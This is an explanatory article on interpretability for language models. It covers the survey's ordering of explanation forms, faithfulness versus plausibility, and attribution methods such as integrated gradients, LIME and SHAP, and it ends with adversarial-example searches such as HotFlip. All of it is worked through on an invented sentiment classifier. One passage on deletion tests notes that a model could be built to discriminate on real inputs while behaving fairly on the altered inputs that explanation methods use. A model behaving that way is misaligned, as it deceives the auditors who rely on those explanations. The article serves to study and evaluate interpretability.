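# Levels of abstraction in explaining AI models, from highlighted words to sentences and rules

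## How explanations of a model are ordered and judged

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that deals with explaining models to people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a definition that much later work borrows: being able to put an explanation into terms that a person can understand. Neural networks are hard to explain because nobody writes their decisions by hand. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Even the engineers can learn almost nothing from reading the finished weights about why the network gave one answer and not another.

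That matters when such models sort job applications. *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (Madsen, 2024) mentions hiring systems that preferred "Chess club member" on a résumé to "Women's Chess Club member", and one that required a computer science degree for a hospital typist job. A fairness test can catch the chess club problem because testers know to look for gender bias. Hardly anyone would think to test for the typist problem, so it is probably found only when someone asks for an explanation of a particular rejection.

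An explanation of a model could be a few highlighted words, a sentence, a similar case from the training data or a general rule. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, surveyed these forms for models that process language and ranked them by how abstract they are. They also proposed that the more abstract forms are usually easier to understand but may be less true to the model.

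### A model small enough to check by hand

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, for example, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) started each word's embedding as small random numbers, which training adjusted along with the rest of the network. The model does arithmetic on the embeddings, producing intermediate results called activations, and then outputs probabilities, one for each label (such as "positive" or "negative") if it is a classifier, or one for each possible next token if it is a chatbot.

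The gradient of an output is the rate at which it changes when some number feeding into it changes slightly. Training uses gradients to determine which way to adjust the weights. Many explanation methods use them to find which parts of an input the output is most sensitive to.

Most of the survey's examples come from sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable. Socher and colleagues built the standard dataset for this task from 11,855 sentences in film reviews, with human judgements on 215,154 phrases inside them. One review reads "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", and its correct label is negative.

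Here is an invented classifier for that review. Let h, b and u equal 1 when the words "handsome", "but" and "unfulfilling" are present, and 0 when they are absent. The score is

s = 2h − u − 2bu

and the prediction is positive when s is above 0, otherwise negative. So "handsome" adds 2 and "unfulfilling" takes off 1. "But" takes off a further 2, though only when "unfulfilling" is there too. "Suspense" and "drama" have no effect. For the full review s = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, and the prediction is negative. Dropping words gives eight possible inputs:

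| Input | h | b | u | Score s | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| suspense drama | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| handsome suspense drama | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | positive |
| but suspense drama | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| unfulfilling suspense drama | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | negative |
| handsome but suspense drama | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | positive |
| handsome unfulfilling suspense drama | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
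| but unfulfilling suspense drama | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | negative |
| handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | negative |

The invented model's treatment of "but" has some basis in real networks. Socher and colleagues reported that their best network learned to let the phrase after "but" dominate the overall sentiment. In the invented model, "handsome suspense drama" scores 2 with or without "but", yet the word decides the outcome when it is next to "unfulfilling". An explanation that gives "but" one fixed weight would have difficulty accounting for both cases.

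(The survey illustrates its methods with an imaginary model of its own, which gets this same review wrong: it gives the correct label, negative, a probability of only 0.18. The classifier above is a different one and gets the review right.)

The formula of a model this small is visible, so anyone can compare an explanation with what the model computes. Nobody can do this with a working neural network, and much of the argument in the field comes from this.

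### Explaining after the fact, or building the explanation in

A model has built-in, or intrinsic, interpretability when its formula also serves as its explanation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes this as constraining a model's architecture so that the architecture itself provides the explanation, and names decision trees and linear regression as the classic cases. Even these qualify only if they are small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that a person be able to inspect the whole model and work out its output for a given input, and it limits the depth of its decision trees to meet this requirement.

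A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied after training to a model that was not designed to be explained. The survey covers only this kind of explanation. Post-hoc methods work on models already in use and cannot make them perform worse, but the explanations they produce may have little to do with the model.

A similar worry applies to built-in explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Attention is the standard cautionary example. Some networks compute attention weights, which set how much each position in the text contributes to the next step of the calculation, and people began to read these weights as a measure of how much each word mattered. But the weights apply to activations, in which earlier parts of the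 network may have already mixed information from different words. A large weight at the position of "but" may reflect information from "unfulfilling".

The three researchers who wrote the survey argued in the 2024 paper, with Lakkaraju, that neither approach had been fruitful. In their view, built-in models tend to perform worse, suit only narrow tasks, or rest on unsupported claims, while post-hoc methods go through a cycle in which one group proposes a method and another debunks it. This is a reason to treat the ordering they had published three years earlier as a record of what people have tried, not as evidence that the methods work.

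### The ordering

The survey groups methods by what they communicate to a reader and sets aside, for this purpose, how the algorithm gets there. It starts from a standard division by scope. A local explanation covers one prediction and a global explanation covers the model as a whole. The survey adds class explanations, which cover one of the model's output classes. From least to most abstract, the ten forms are:

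| Scope | Form | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Input features | Which tokens mattered most for this prediction? |
| Local | Adversarial examples | What would break this prediction? |
| Local | Influential examples | Which training examples influenced it? |
| Local | Counterfactuals | What would the model accept as a valid opposite of this input? |
| Local | Natural language | How might a sentence account for this prediction? |
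| Class | Concepts | Which concepts, such as film genre, can explain a class? |
| Global | Vocabulary | How does the model relate words to each other? |
| Global | Ensembles of local explanations | Which examples are representative of the model? |
| Global | Linguistic information | What facts about language, such as grammar, does the model use? |
| Global | Rules | Which general rules summarise some aspect of the model? |

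Input-feature explanations are at the bottom of the local group because they highlight tokens, so they can only show what is already in the text. Sentences are at the top because they can include ideas from outside the text, for example that the reviewer's disappointment outweighs the compliment.

The survey notes that some published work confuses adversarial examples with counterfactuals. Both change the input until the prediction flips. An adversarial example does this without changing the correct label, so the new prediction is a mistake. For example, deleting "but" from the review leaves "handsome unfulfilling suspense drama", which a human reader would still call negative, but the invented model scores it 1 and predicts positive. A counterfactual also changes the correct label. Deleting "but unfulfilling" leaves only praise, which the model scores 2, correctly predicting positive.

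Madsen and colleagues also sort methods by how much access to the model each one needs, which is independent of the form the explanation takes. Highlighted words, for example, can come from an algorithm that only runs the model on altered inputs or from one that needs gradients.

The survey describes its order as "only approximate". Global explanations are generally more abstract than local ones, but the survey gives a counterexample. Printing all the weights explains the whole model, yet it is arguably the least abstract explanation anyone could give. The list also leaves out explanations that depend on a model designed to produce readable intermediate steps, and its class group contains only one form.

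Ensembles are also hard to place in this order. In the survey's one worked example, an ensemble consists of the highlighted words for each of a few representative inputs. This repeats the least abstract form of explanation several times, yet ensembles rank third from the top. The order seems to combine how much of the model an explanation covers with how general its terms are, which often rise together but don't have to. It would be unwise to rely on the difference between neighbouring rows, but the difference between highlighted words and rules is more reliable.

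### What makes an explanation good

Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which papers had often blurred. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to current language models and describes a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent, whether or not it is correct.

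The explanation "The prediction is negative because the review calls the film unfulfilling" leaves out something essential about the invented model, though most people would accept it. If "but" is removed and "unfulfilling" stays, the prediction turns positive. The explanation "The word 'unfulfilling' outweighs 'handsome' only because 'but' is there too" is clumsier but much more faithful to the model.

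Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also point out that such explanations arise easily, because a text generator trained on explanations written by people learns to produce what people find convincing, and nothing in the training ties its output to the model's reasoning.

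Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't help, they argue, because anyone who could answer would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't prove it faithful either. Their fictional counterexample is a highlighter that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights were false every time.

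Faithfulness has to be tested indirectly, for example by deleting the supposedly important words and checking whether the prediction changes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. When Sun and co-authors trained models to do better on one test of whether written step-by-step reasoning is faithful, the models did not consistently improve on other tests. Madsen found that the faithfulness of ordinary post-hoc explanations depends on the model and the task. It therefore makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is on a given model and task than whether it is faithful at all, as Jacovi and Goldberg had urged.

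Simulatability is the third quality, and the easiest to measure. Here it means how well a person who has read an explanation can predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it in two ways. In one test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions and then guessed its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations added and guessed again. The change in accuracy measured how much the explanations helped. In the other test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version, with and without an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that nobody could do well just by guessing the correct label.

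The invented model shows why the editing test is hard to pass. Someone who has read only that the review is negative because of "unfulfilling" would expect "handsome unfulfilling suspense drama" to be negative too, but the model predicts positive. Someone who has read the clumsier sentence would predict this correctly.

Better prediction is therefore some evidence of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses it this way, reporting that when models predicted another language model's behaviour, seeing that model's explanations of its own answers raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But these predictors were models, and Madsen and colleagues caution in their survey that simulated users give over-optimistic results about what will inform a person. An explanation can also help prediction just by giving the answer away, so in the first of their two tests, Hase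 and Bansal explained one set of inputs and tested predictions on another.

Plausibility and simulatability both concern the reader, but an explanation can have one without the other. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate the explanations and found no sign that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped.

The vocabulary is confusing because some terms have more than one meaning. The survey calls faithfulness "functional groundedness", a term it takes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who used "functionally-grounded evaluation" for any evaluation without human subjects that used a formal property, such as how few features a model relies on, as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation. A very short explanation could do well by that standard and still be quite wrong about the model. The survey's other main term, "human-groundedness", covers whether explanations are useful to people,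 and the survey treats "simulatability" as another name for it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had earlier used "simulatability" for a kind of transparency that belongs to an entire model and involves no separate explanation.

### The trade-off as two claims

The survey's proposal that abstraction brings understanding at the cost of faithfulness contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

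The comprehension claim is that people find more abstract forms of explanation easier to understand. Researchers could test this by showing people different forms of explanation for the same model and measuring how well those people predict its behaviour. Ratings would be weaker evidence, because Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not reliably indicate how much the explanations helped them predict a model's behaviour.

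The faithfulness claim is that more abstract forms reflect the model less accurately. Either this claim or the comprehension claim could be true without the other. Madsen and colleagues, who wrote the survey, came close to saying this in 2024, when they called the question of how understandable an explanation is "orthogonal" to its faithfulness.

In the survey, they had called the trade-off necessary, mainly because social science has observed that people want an explanation to pick out one or two causes from a possibly endless number. Such an explanation omits the other causes, so it cannot reflect the model perfectly. This seems right, but it is an argument about brevity and does not show that a rule must lose more than a highlight does. Highlighting only the word "unfulfilling" is as selective as an explanation can be. Highlighting is also the least abstract form on the list, yet here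 it loses the role of "but" completely.

Measurement is the other obstacle. One can check an adversarial example by running the model to see that the prediction changed and confirming that the correct label did not, but there is no agreed test for highlighted words. The two forms have no common scale of faithfulness, and the survey offers no quantitative comparison between methods because no unified benchmark existed. It therefore says only that abstract forms are "typically" easier to understand and "may" reflect the model less.

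## Highlighting the words that mattered

The least abstract explanations in the survey's ordering give each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output. Researchers call this feature attribution. With text, software usually highlights the words, with stronger colour for larger scores and sometimes two colours to separate words that raised the output from words that lowered it.

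"Contributed" has several reasonable definitions, and the popular methods use different ones. On the invented classifier, whose score is s = 2h − u − 2bu, they produce two different sets of numbers for the same review, both correctly calculated.

### Gradients

The simplest method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input. In the full review, h, b and u all equal 1. The gradient of s is 2 with respect to h, −1 − 2b with respect to u, and −2u with respect to b. With "but" present, the gradient for u is −3, and the gradient for b is −2. The method treats a word's presence as if it could vary smoothly, though a word is either there or not.

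A real network takes in many numbers for each word, so each word has many gradients. Madsen and colleagues explain that software often combines these into one score by measuring their overall size, which discards the sign. The reader then learns that a word mattered but not in which direction.

A common variant multiplies each gradient by its input. All three inputs are 1 here, so the word scores stay at 2 for "handsome", −3 for "unfulfilling" and −2 for "but". They add up to −3, although the model's score is −1. The totals differ because the gradients for "but" and "unfulfilling" each include the full effect of their shared term, −2bu, so the sum counts it twice.

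Occlusion gives the same three numbers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as masking one token at a time and measuring the change in the output. Removing "but" changes s from −1 to 1, so "but" contributed −2. The two methods agree here only because s changes linearly as any single word fades out. In a real network, the gradient describes very small changes and can be badly wrong about large ones. It can be zero for a word that matters, because many networks contain units that output 0 for every negative input, and a small change to such an input has no effect.

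### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addressed the problem of zero gradients by collecting gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline, an input that is supposed to carry no information. For text this can be an embedding made of zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient on the way. The score of feature i is

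IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where f is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

For the invented model, the baseline is the review without its three active words. At any point on the path, h, b and u all equal α. The gradient for "unfulfilling" is −1 − 2α, which goes from −1 to −3 and averages −2. The gradient for "but" is −2α, which averages −1, and the gradient for "handsome" is always 2. These averages are the words' scores, and they sum to −1, which equals the model's score for the review minus its score for the baseline. This property, called completeness, is one of the main arguments for the method.

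However, the scores can change with the choice of baseline. Most of the path also passes through inputs that correspond to no text, since an embedding halfway between "unfulfilling" and zero is not the embedding of any word.

### LIME

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no gradients and works with any model that one can run. For text it goes roughly like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by masking random words.
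2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Fit a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original and penalising non-zero coefficients so that most words get a score of 0.
4. Report the coefficients as the explanation.

The result depends on which copies count as close. Suppose LIME fits the invented model's score with no penalty and gives all eight possible inputs equal weight. The best-fitting line is then 2h − 2u − b + 0.5. If LIME uses only the full review and the three copies with one word missing, the line is 2h − 3u − 2b + 2. The weight on "but" doubles, even though the model and the review are the same. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise found that the weighting substantially changes how a method divides non-linear effects among features. Random sampling also adds variation,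 which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook.

The paper that introduced LIME tested it on non-experts, who could use its explanations to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. That is useful, but an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighter example showed.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

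Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are words. The method starts from an empty review, adds the words one at a time in some order, and records how much each addition changes the score. A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score over all possible orders.

"Unfulfilling" arrives before "but" in half of the orders and takes off 1. In the other half it arrives after "but" and takes off 3, so its Shapley value is −2. "But" changes nothing when it comes first and takes off 2 when it comes second, for an average of −1. "Handsome" always adds 2. In general, with d features,

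φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. These values are complete too. They match the integrated gradients for this small model, but on a real network the two methods can disagree.

Computing the sum requires the model's output for every subset of the features. Three words have 8 subsets, 20 words have about a million, and 100 words have about 10³⁰, so nobody computes exact values for a paragraph this way.

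*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, a method that needs less computation. It fits a linear model to altered inputs, as LIME does, but weights each input that keeps k of the d features by (d − 1) divided by the product of k, (d − k) and the number of subsets of size k. The empty input and the full one get infinite weight, which in practice forces the linear model to match the classifier's output on both exactly. For the invented classifier, this fixes the constant at 0 and the sum of the scores at −1. The six remaining inputs each get a weight of 1/3, and the best fit again gives scores of 2, −2 and −1. The regression reproduces the Shapley values exactly when it includes every subset, but real software samples far fewer and so reports estimates.

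Methods that use sampling still need a definition of what it means for a word to be absent. Software can delete the word, mask it or average over replacements, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that whether Kernel SHAP is correct depends on this choice.

### What the scores leave out

| Method | "handsome" | "unfulfilling" | "but" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
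| Removing one word at a time | 2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Removing "but" alone flips the prediction to positive, while removing "handsome" leaves it negative. Yet in the two complete methods "but" has the smallest score of the three words, half that of "handsome", so a reader would probably take it for the least important.

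Completeness causes this. "But" and "unfulfilling" take off 2 together, and a method whose scores must add up to the output has to split that 2 between them. Each word gets half, although removing either one would undo the whole effect. The gradient scores fail completeness, but here they give the right answer about removal: −1 minus −2 is 1, a positive prediction. Neither set of scores can show that "but" matters only next to "unfulfilling", since each word gets just one number. (Anchors, a related method, reports a short list of words that together are enough to hold the prediction in place.)

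### Testing whether highlights are faithful

The deletion test comes in two forms, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses both. The first, often called comprehensiveness, replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and checks whether the probability of the correct next token falls sharply. The second, often called sufficiency, blanks out everything except those tokens and checks that the probability does not fall much.

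In both, a model that has only seen ordinary sentences may react to the gaps themselves, so its output might change even if the missing words were unimportant. LIME and Kernel SHAP also query the model on altered inputs, so the problem affects the explanations as well as their tests. Madsen and colleagues note that a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real inputs but behaves well on altered ones, so that its explanations make it look fair.

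One partial remedy is to remove less of the text. In soft masking, each word is kept with a probability equal to its attribution score, so high-scoring words usually stay. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the existing version of this test is biased toward methods that assign larger scores, because keeping more words makes the output easier to preserve. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while integrated gradients, a standard method, kept 18. The random scores therefore did better on the sufficiency test (0.132 against 0.089), even though they carry no information about which words mattered.

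Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words, then compared eight methods with random scores on five datasets and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On average, all eight methods then beat random scores on sufficiency, but at least two established methods still fell below random on comprehensiveness for each model. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan designed, had the best average on comprehensiveness. They also observed that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. The models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or the methods may put their top words in the wrong order. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

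Retraining addresses the problem of strange inputs more directly. The tester masks the supposedly important words throughout the training data, trains a new model on the result, and measures how much accuracy drops. Masked words no longer make the input unusual, because the new model was trained on text that contains them. But the new model is not the one being explained, and it may learn to get the same information from words that the original ignored. If reviews contain both "dull" and "boring", masking either word would reduce accuracy only slightly, even if the original model relied entirely on one of them.

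Developers can also prepare the model in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness only relative to changes included in the model's training, such as swapping a word for a mask token. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance. This standard is cleaner than most, but it doesn't help with the many models that were never trained on masks.

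Synthetic tasks avoid the issue because the researcher knows which words matter. The researcher builds data in which only certain words can determine the label, trains a model until it gets the labels right, and checks whether the method highlights those words. Madsen and colleagues report in their survey that the faithfulness of integrated gradients varied from task to task in work of this kind. A good result on a synthetic task is therefore weak evidence about any other task.

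### The impossibility theorems

These tests don't rule out a better method that would pass them all. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of methods cannot be used to answer some of the most common questions people have, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the model's estimate of their creditworthiness, or whether the model responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

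The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The proof also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a simple bent line outside it, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can.

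The idea of the proof can be shown with a single feature. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. If the model's output rises as the feature increases near the input, changing the model far from the input can change the average, and therefore the score, without affecting behaviour near the input. A suitable change can give the score any value. The same is true for a model whose output falls near the input, so a rising model and a falling one can have the same score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

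A user who sees only the score therefore cannot be sure of beating a coin toss. Whatever rule the user applies to decide between "rising" and "falling", its guaranteed success rates on rising and falling models add up to at most 1, a total that someone who ignores the explanation can also achieve.

That is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the true answers by moving one feature up and down and rerunning the network, then tried to recover those answers from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no better than guessing on images. Gradients have an advantage for questions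 about very small changes because they depend only on the model's behaviour at the input, not on a distant baseline.

None of the eight datasets was text. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the invented classifier, because each word is either present or absent and so takes only two values, although the misleading score for "but" shows a similar mismatch between the method and the question. The researchers' advice to decide on the question and then query the model directly is easy to apply to text. Checking whether the prediction survives without "but" takes one run. For checking whether a model responds to a 5% change in any of ten features, the researchers calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of responses with no false alarms, provided that the model's output never changes faster than its input.

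Later theorems trace the problem to the model's complexity. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied models of tabular data and asked whether an explanation rules out any possible behaviour of the model that the prediction alone does not. A gradient at one input does not if the model could be any differentiable function, and neither do SHAP values if it could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple, for example that its gradients change slowly or that its tree is shallow. So readers can learn little from one highlighted sentence about how the model treats other sentences, unless they also have some guarantee about the model.

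Strongly correlated features create another problem, because equally good models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a ranking faithful to each model must then change when the developer retrains, unless it leaves the correlated features unordered.

### Long prompts and generated text

A classifier produces one label, but a chatbot produces a long string of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. An attribution method can therefore highlight the chatbot's own earlier words as well as the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". For the token "noir", a method may mostly highlight "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next, but someone who wants to know where the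 meaning came from needs to see "black" highlighted.

Nguyen measured this effect by applying integrated gradients to answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, gave to 120 factual questions. On average, 29% of the attribution went to the model's own earlier words, 25% to the question, 10% to the developer's standing instructions and 36% to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed. The ranking of words also changed when Nguyen explained a token's probability instead of the raw score behind it, even though both describe the same choice. A highlighted transcript is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were scored and which quantity was explained.

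Integrated gradients fell well short of completeness on OLMoE. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. As the method moves from the baseline to the real input, the selection of sub-networks can jump, and gradients don't capture jumps. Even with 200 steps along the path, the shortfall between the scores and the change they should add up to was typically 47%. Freezing the selection reduced it to 17%. Because the method isn't complete here, it strictly falls outside the impossibility theorem, though losing a guarantee by accident is hardly a point in its favour. Its rankings still beat random ones for 91% of tokens in a deletion test, which is more encouraging.

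When a model reasons in several written steps, a sentence in the prompt may affect the final answer only through an intermediate step. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence. They score how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it, set negative scores to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and multiply along each path back to the prompt. Suppose an answer depends 80% on an intermediate step and 20% on prompt sentence B, and the step depends equally on prompt sentences A and B. Then A gets 40%, and B gets 60% (20% directly and 40% through the step). Counting only direct influence would give A nothing.

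Walker and Ewetz tested the method on school maths problems after inserting irrelevant sentences, so that they knew which sentences should receive credit. On four Llama and Qwen models, with five ways of computing the basic scores, tracing paths spread the credit across the relevant sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in all 40 deletion tests on these problems. The gains were large for methods that replace whole sentences and small or absent for some of the gradient-based ones. The coverage test relies on the assumption that the model used every sentence a careful pupil would need, which may not be true. Dropping negative scores also discards evidence against the answer, so an explanation of the invented model's negative verdict would leave out "handsome".

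With long prompts, people usually want to know which document or passage an answer came from. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed sentences that attribution methods had scored highly, had the model write again, and used a second model to judge whether the new text still supported the original statement. Removing the sentences had a limited effect for every method, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training.

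In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled that memory directly by training a copy of each of three open models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages of context, three from those documents and three from documents the model had never seen. Four attribution methods ranked the passages for the original model and for the trained copy. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the scores to guess which passages the model already knew, the best result was 52%, against 50% for chance.

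They conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the prompt contains information the model already remembers. Whether that is true depends on what one wants from the scores. If the model would give the same answer without a passage, a low score describes its behaviour correctly. But someone who takes that score to mean the passage is irrelevant may discard the document needed to check the answer.

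## Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

A list of scores leaves the reader to guess what the model would have done with a different text. Adversarial examples and counterfactuals show this for one different text at a time. Both flip the prediction, but only a counterfactual also changes the correct label. On the invented classifier, swapping a single word can produce either one:

| Review | Score s | Prediction | Correct label | Form |
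|---|---|---|---|---|
| handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama | −1 | negative | negative | original |
| handsome yet unfulfilling suspense drama | 1 | positive | negative | adversarial example |
| handsome but fulfilling suspense drama | 2 | positive | positive | counterfactual |

"Yet" means the same as "but" here, so a human reader would still call the review negative. But the classifier has no term for "yet", so the extra penalty on "unfulfilling" disappears. This exposes a mistake, because the verdict shouldn't depend on which conjunction the reviewer chose. The swap to "fulfilling" is more reassuring, because it would lead both the model and a human reader to classify the review as favourable.

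Whether an edited text is an adversarial example or a counterfactual depends on its correct label, which nobody has recorded because the text is new. Algorithms that search for adversarial examples use a measure of how similar the edited text is in meaning to the original as a substitute for that label. Algorithms that search for counterfactuals often check only that the prediction changed.

### Facts and foils

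*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) applied findings from the social sciences to explaining models. As Madsen and colleagues summarise them, people often answer a "why" question by comparing what happened (the fact) with something that did not (the foil). *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) writes this question as "Why P rather than Q?" and distinguishes it from "Why P but Q?", which compares two things that both happened. A rejected job applicant might ask why the model rejected them rather than accepting them, or why it rejected them but accepted a colleague. Adversarial examples and counterfactuals address the first kind of question.

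The right explanation can change with the foil, the alternative answer that the model's answer is compared with. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, give the example of a model that has to say where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and answers "the drawer". The relevant words are "not in use" if someone asks why the answer isn't "on the bed", and "clean" if they ask why it isn't "in the laundry hamper". A highlighter could mark all of these words without showing which one rules out which alternative. Edits show this because deleting "not" changes the answer to the bed, while changing "clean" to "dirty" changes it to the hamper.

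This is a good argument for the form, but it comes mostly from research on how people explain things to each other. Madsen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether adversarial examples help people understand a model, and suspected that researchers just assumed they do.

### Searching for adversarial examples

A five-word review and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow about 50,000 single-word swaps, and the number grows very quickly if more than one word can change. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use gradients to avoid trying them all. Their algorithm represents each position in the text as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, all 0 except for a 1 at the word that is there. Swapping word a for word b at position i changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated effect is

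change in J ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

where J is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Running the model once and computing its gradients once gives an estimate for every possible swap.

For the invented classifier, the score s can replace the loss, since raising s makes the correct label, negative, less likely. The gradient for "but" is −2, and the gradient for "yet" is 0 because the model ignores it. Replacing "but" with "yet" therefore changes the score by an estimated 0 − (−2) = 2, from −1 to 1. The estimate is exact for this small model. Replacing "unfulfilling" with "unsatisfying", another word the model ignores, gives a larger change, 0 − (−3) = 3, so HotFlip would choose that swap.

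For longer edits, the algorithm uses beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial edits, recomputes the gradients for each, and adds another swap. Madsen and colleagues point out that building edits one swap at a time can miss changes that only work together, such as a double negative.

The explained model's gradients guide every step of this search, but they don't ensure that the text keeps its meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly studied misspellings, which readers can usually decipher. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. When HotFlip could change up to a tenth of the characters, the classifier mislabeled more than 90% of stories, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. The edits barely affected people, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

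Whole words are harder to swap because most swaps change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). They also barred changes to very common function words, which would normally rule out replacing "but" with "yet". Under these limits, they found only 41 adversarial examples on Socher and colleagues' film reviews, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. HotFlip could therefore show that the invented classifier doesn't recognise "unsatisfying" without revealing its odd dependence on "but".

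Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, start from meaning instead. Their method, SEA (for "semantically equivalent adversaries"), produces paraphrases by translating a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English. The translation models give each paraphrase a probability, but these probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide its probability among them. SEA therefore compares each paraphrase x′ with the probability of getting the original sentence x back unchanged:

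S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

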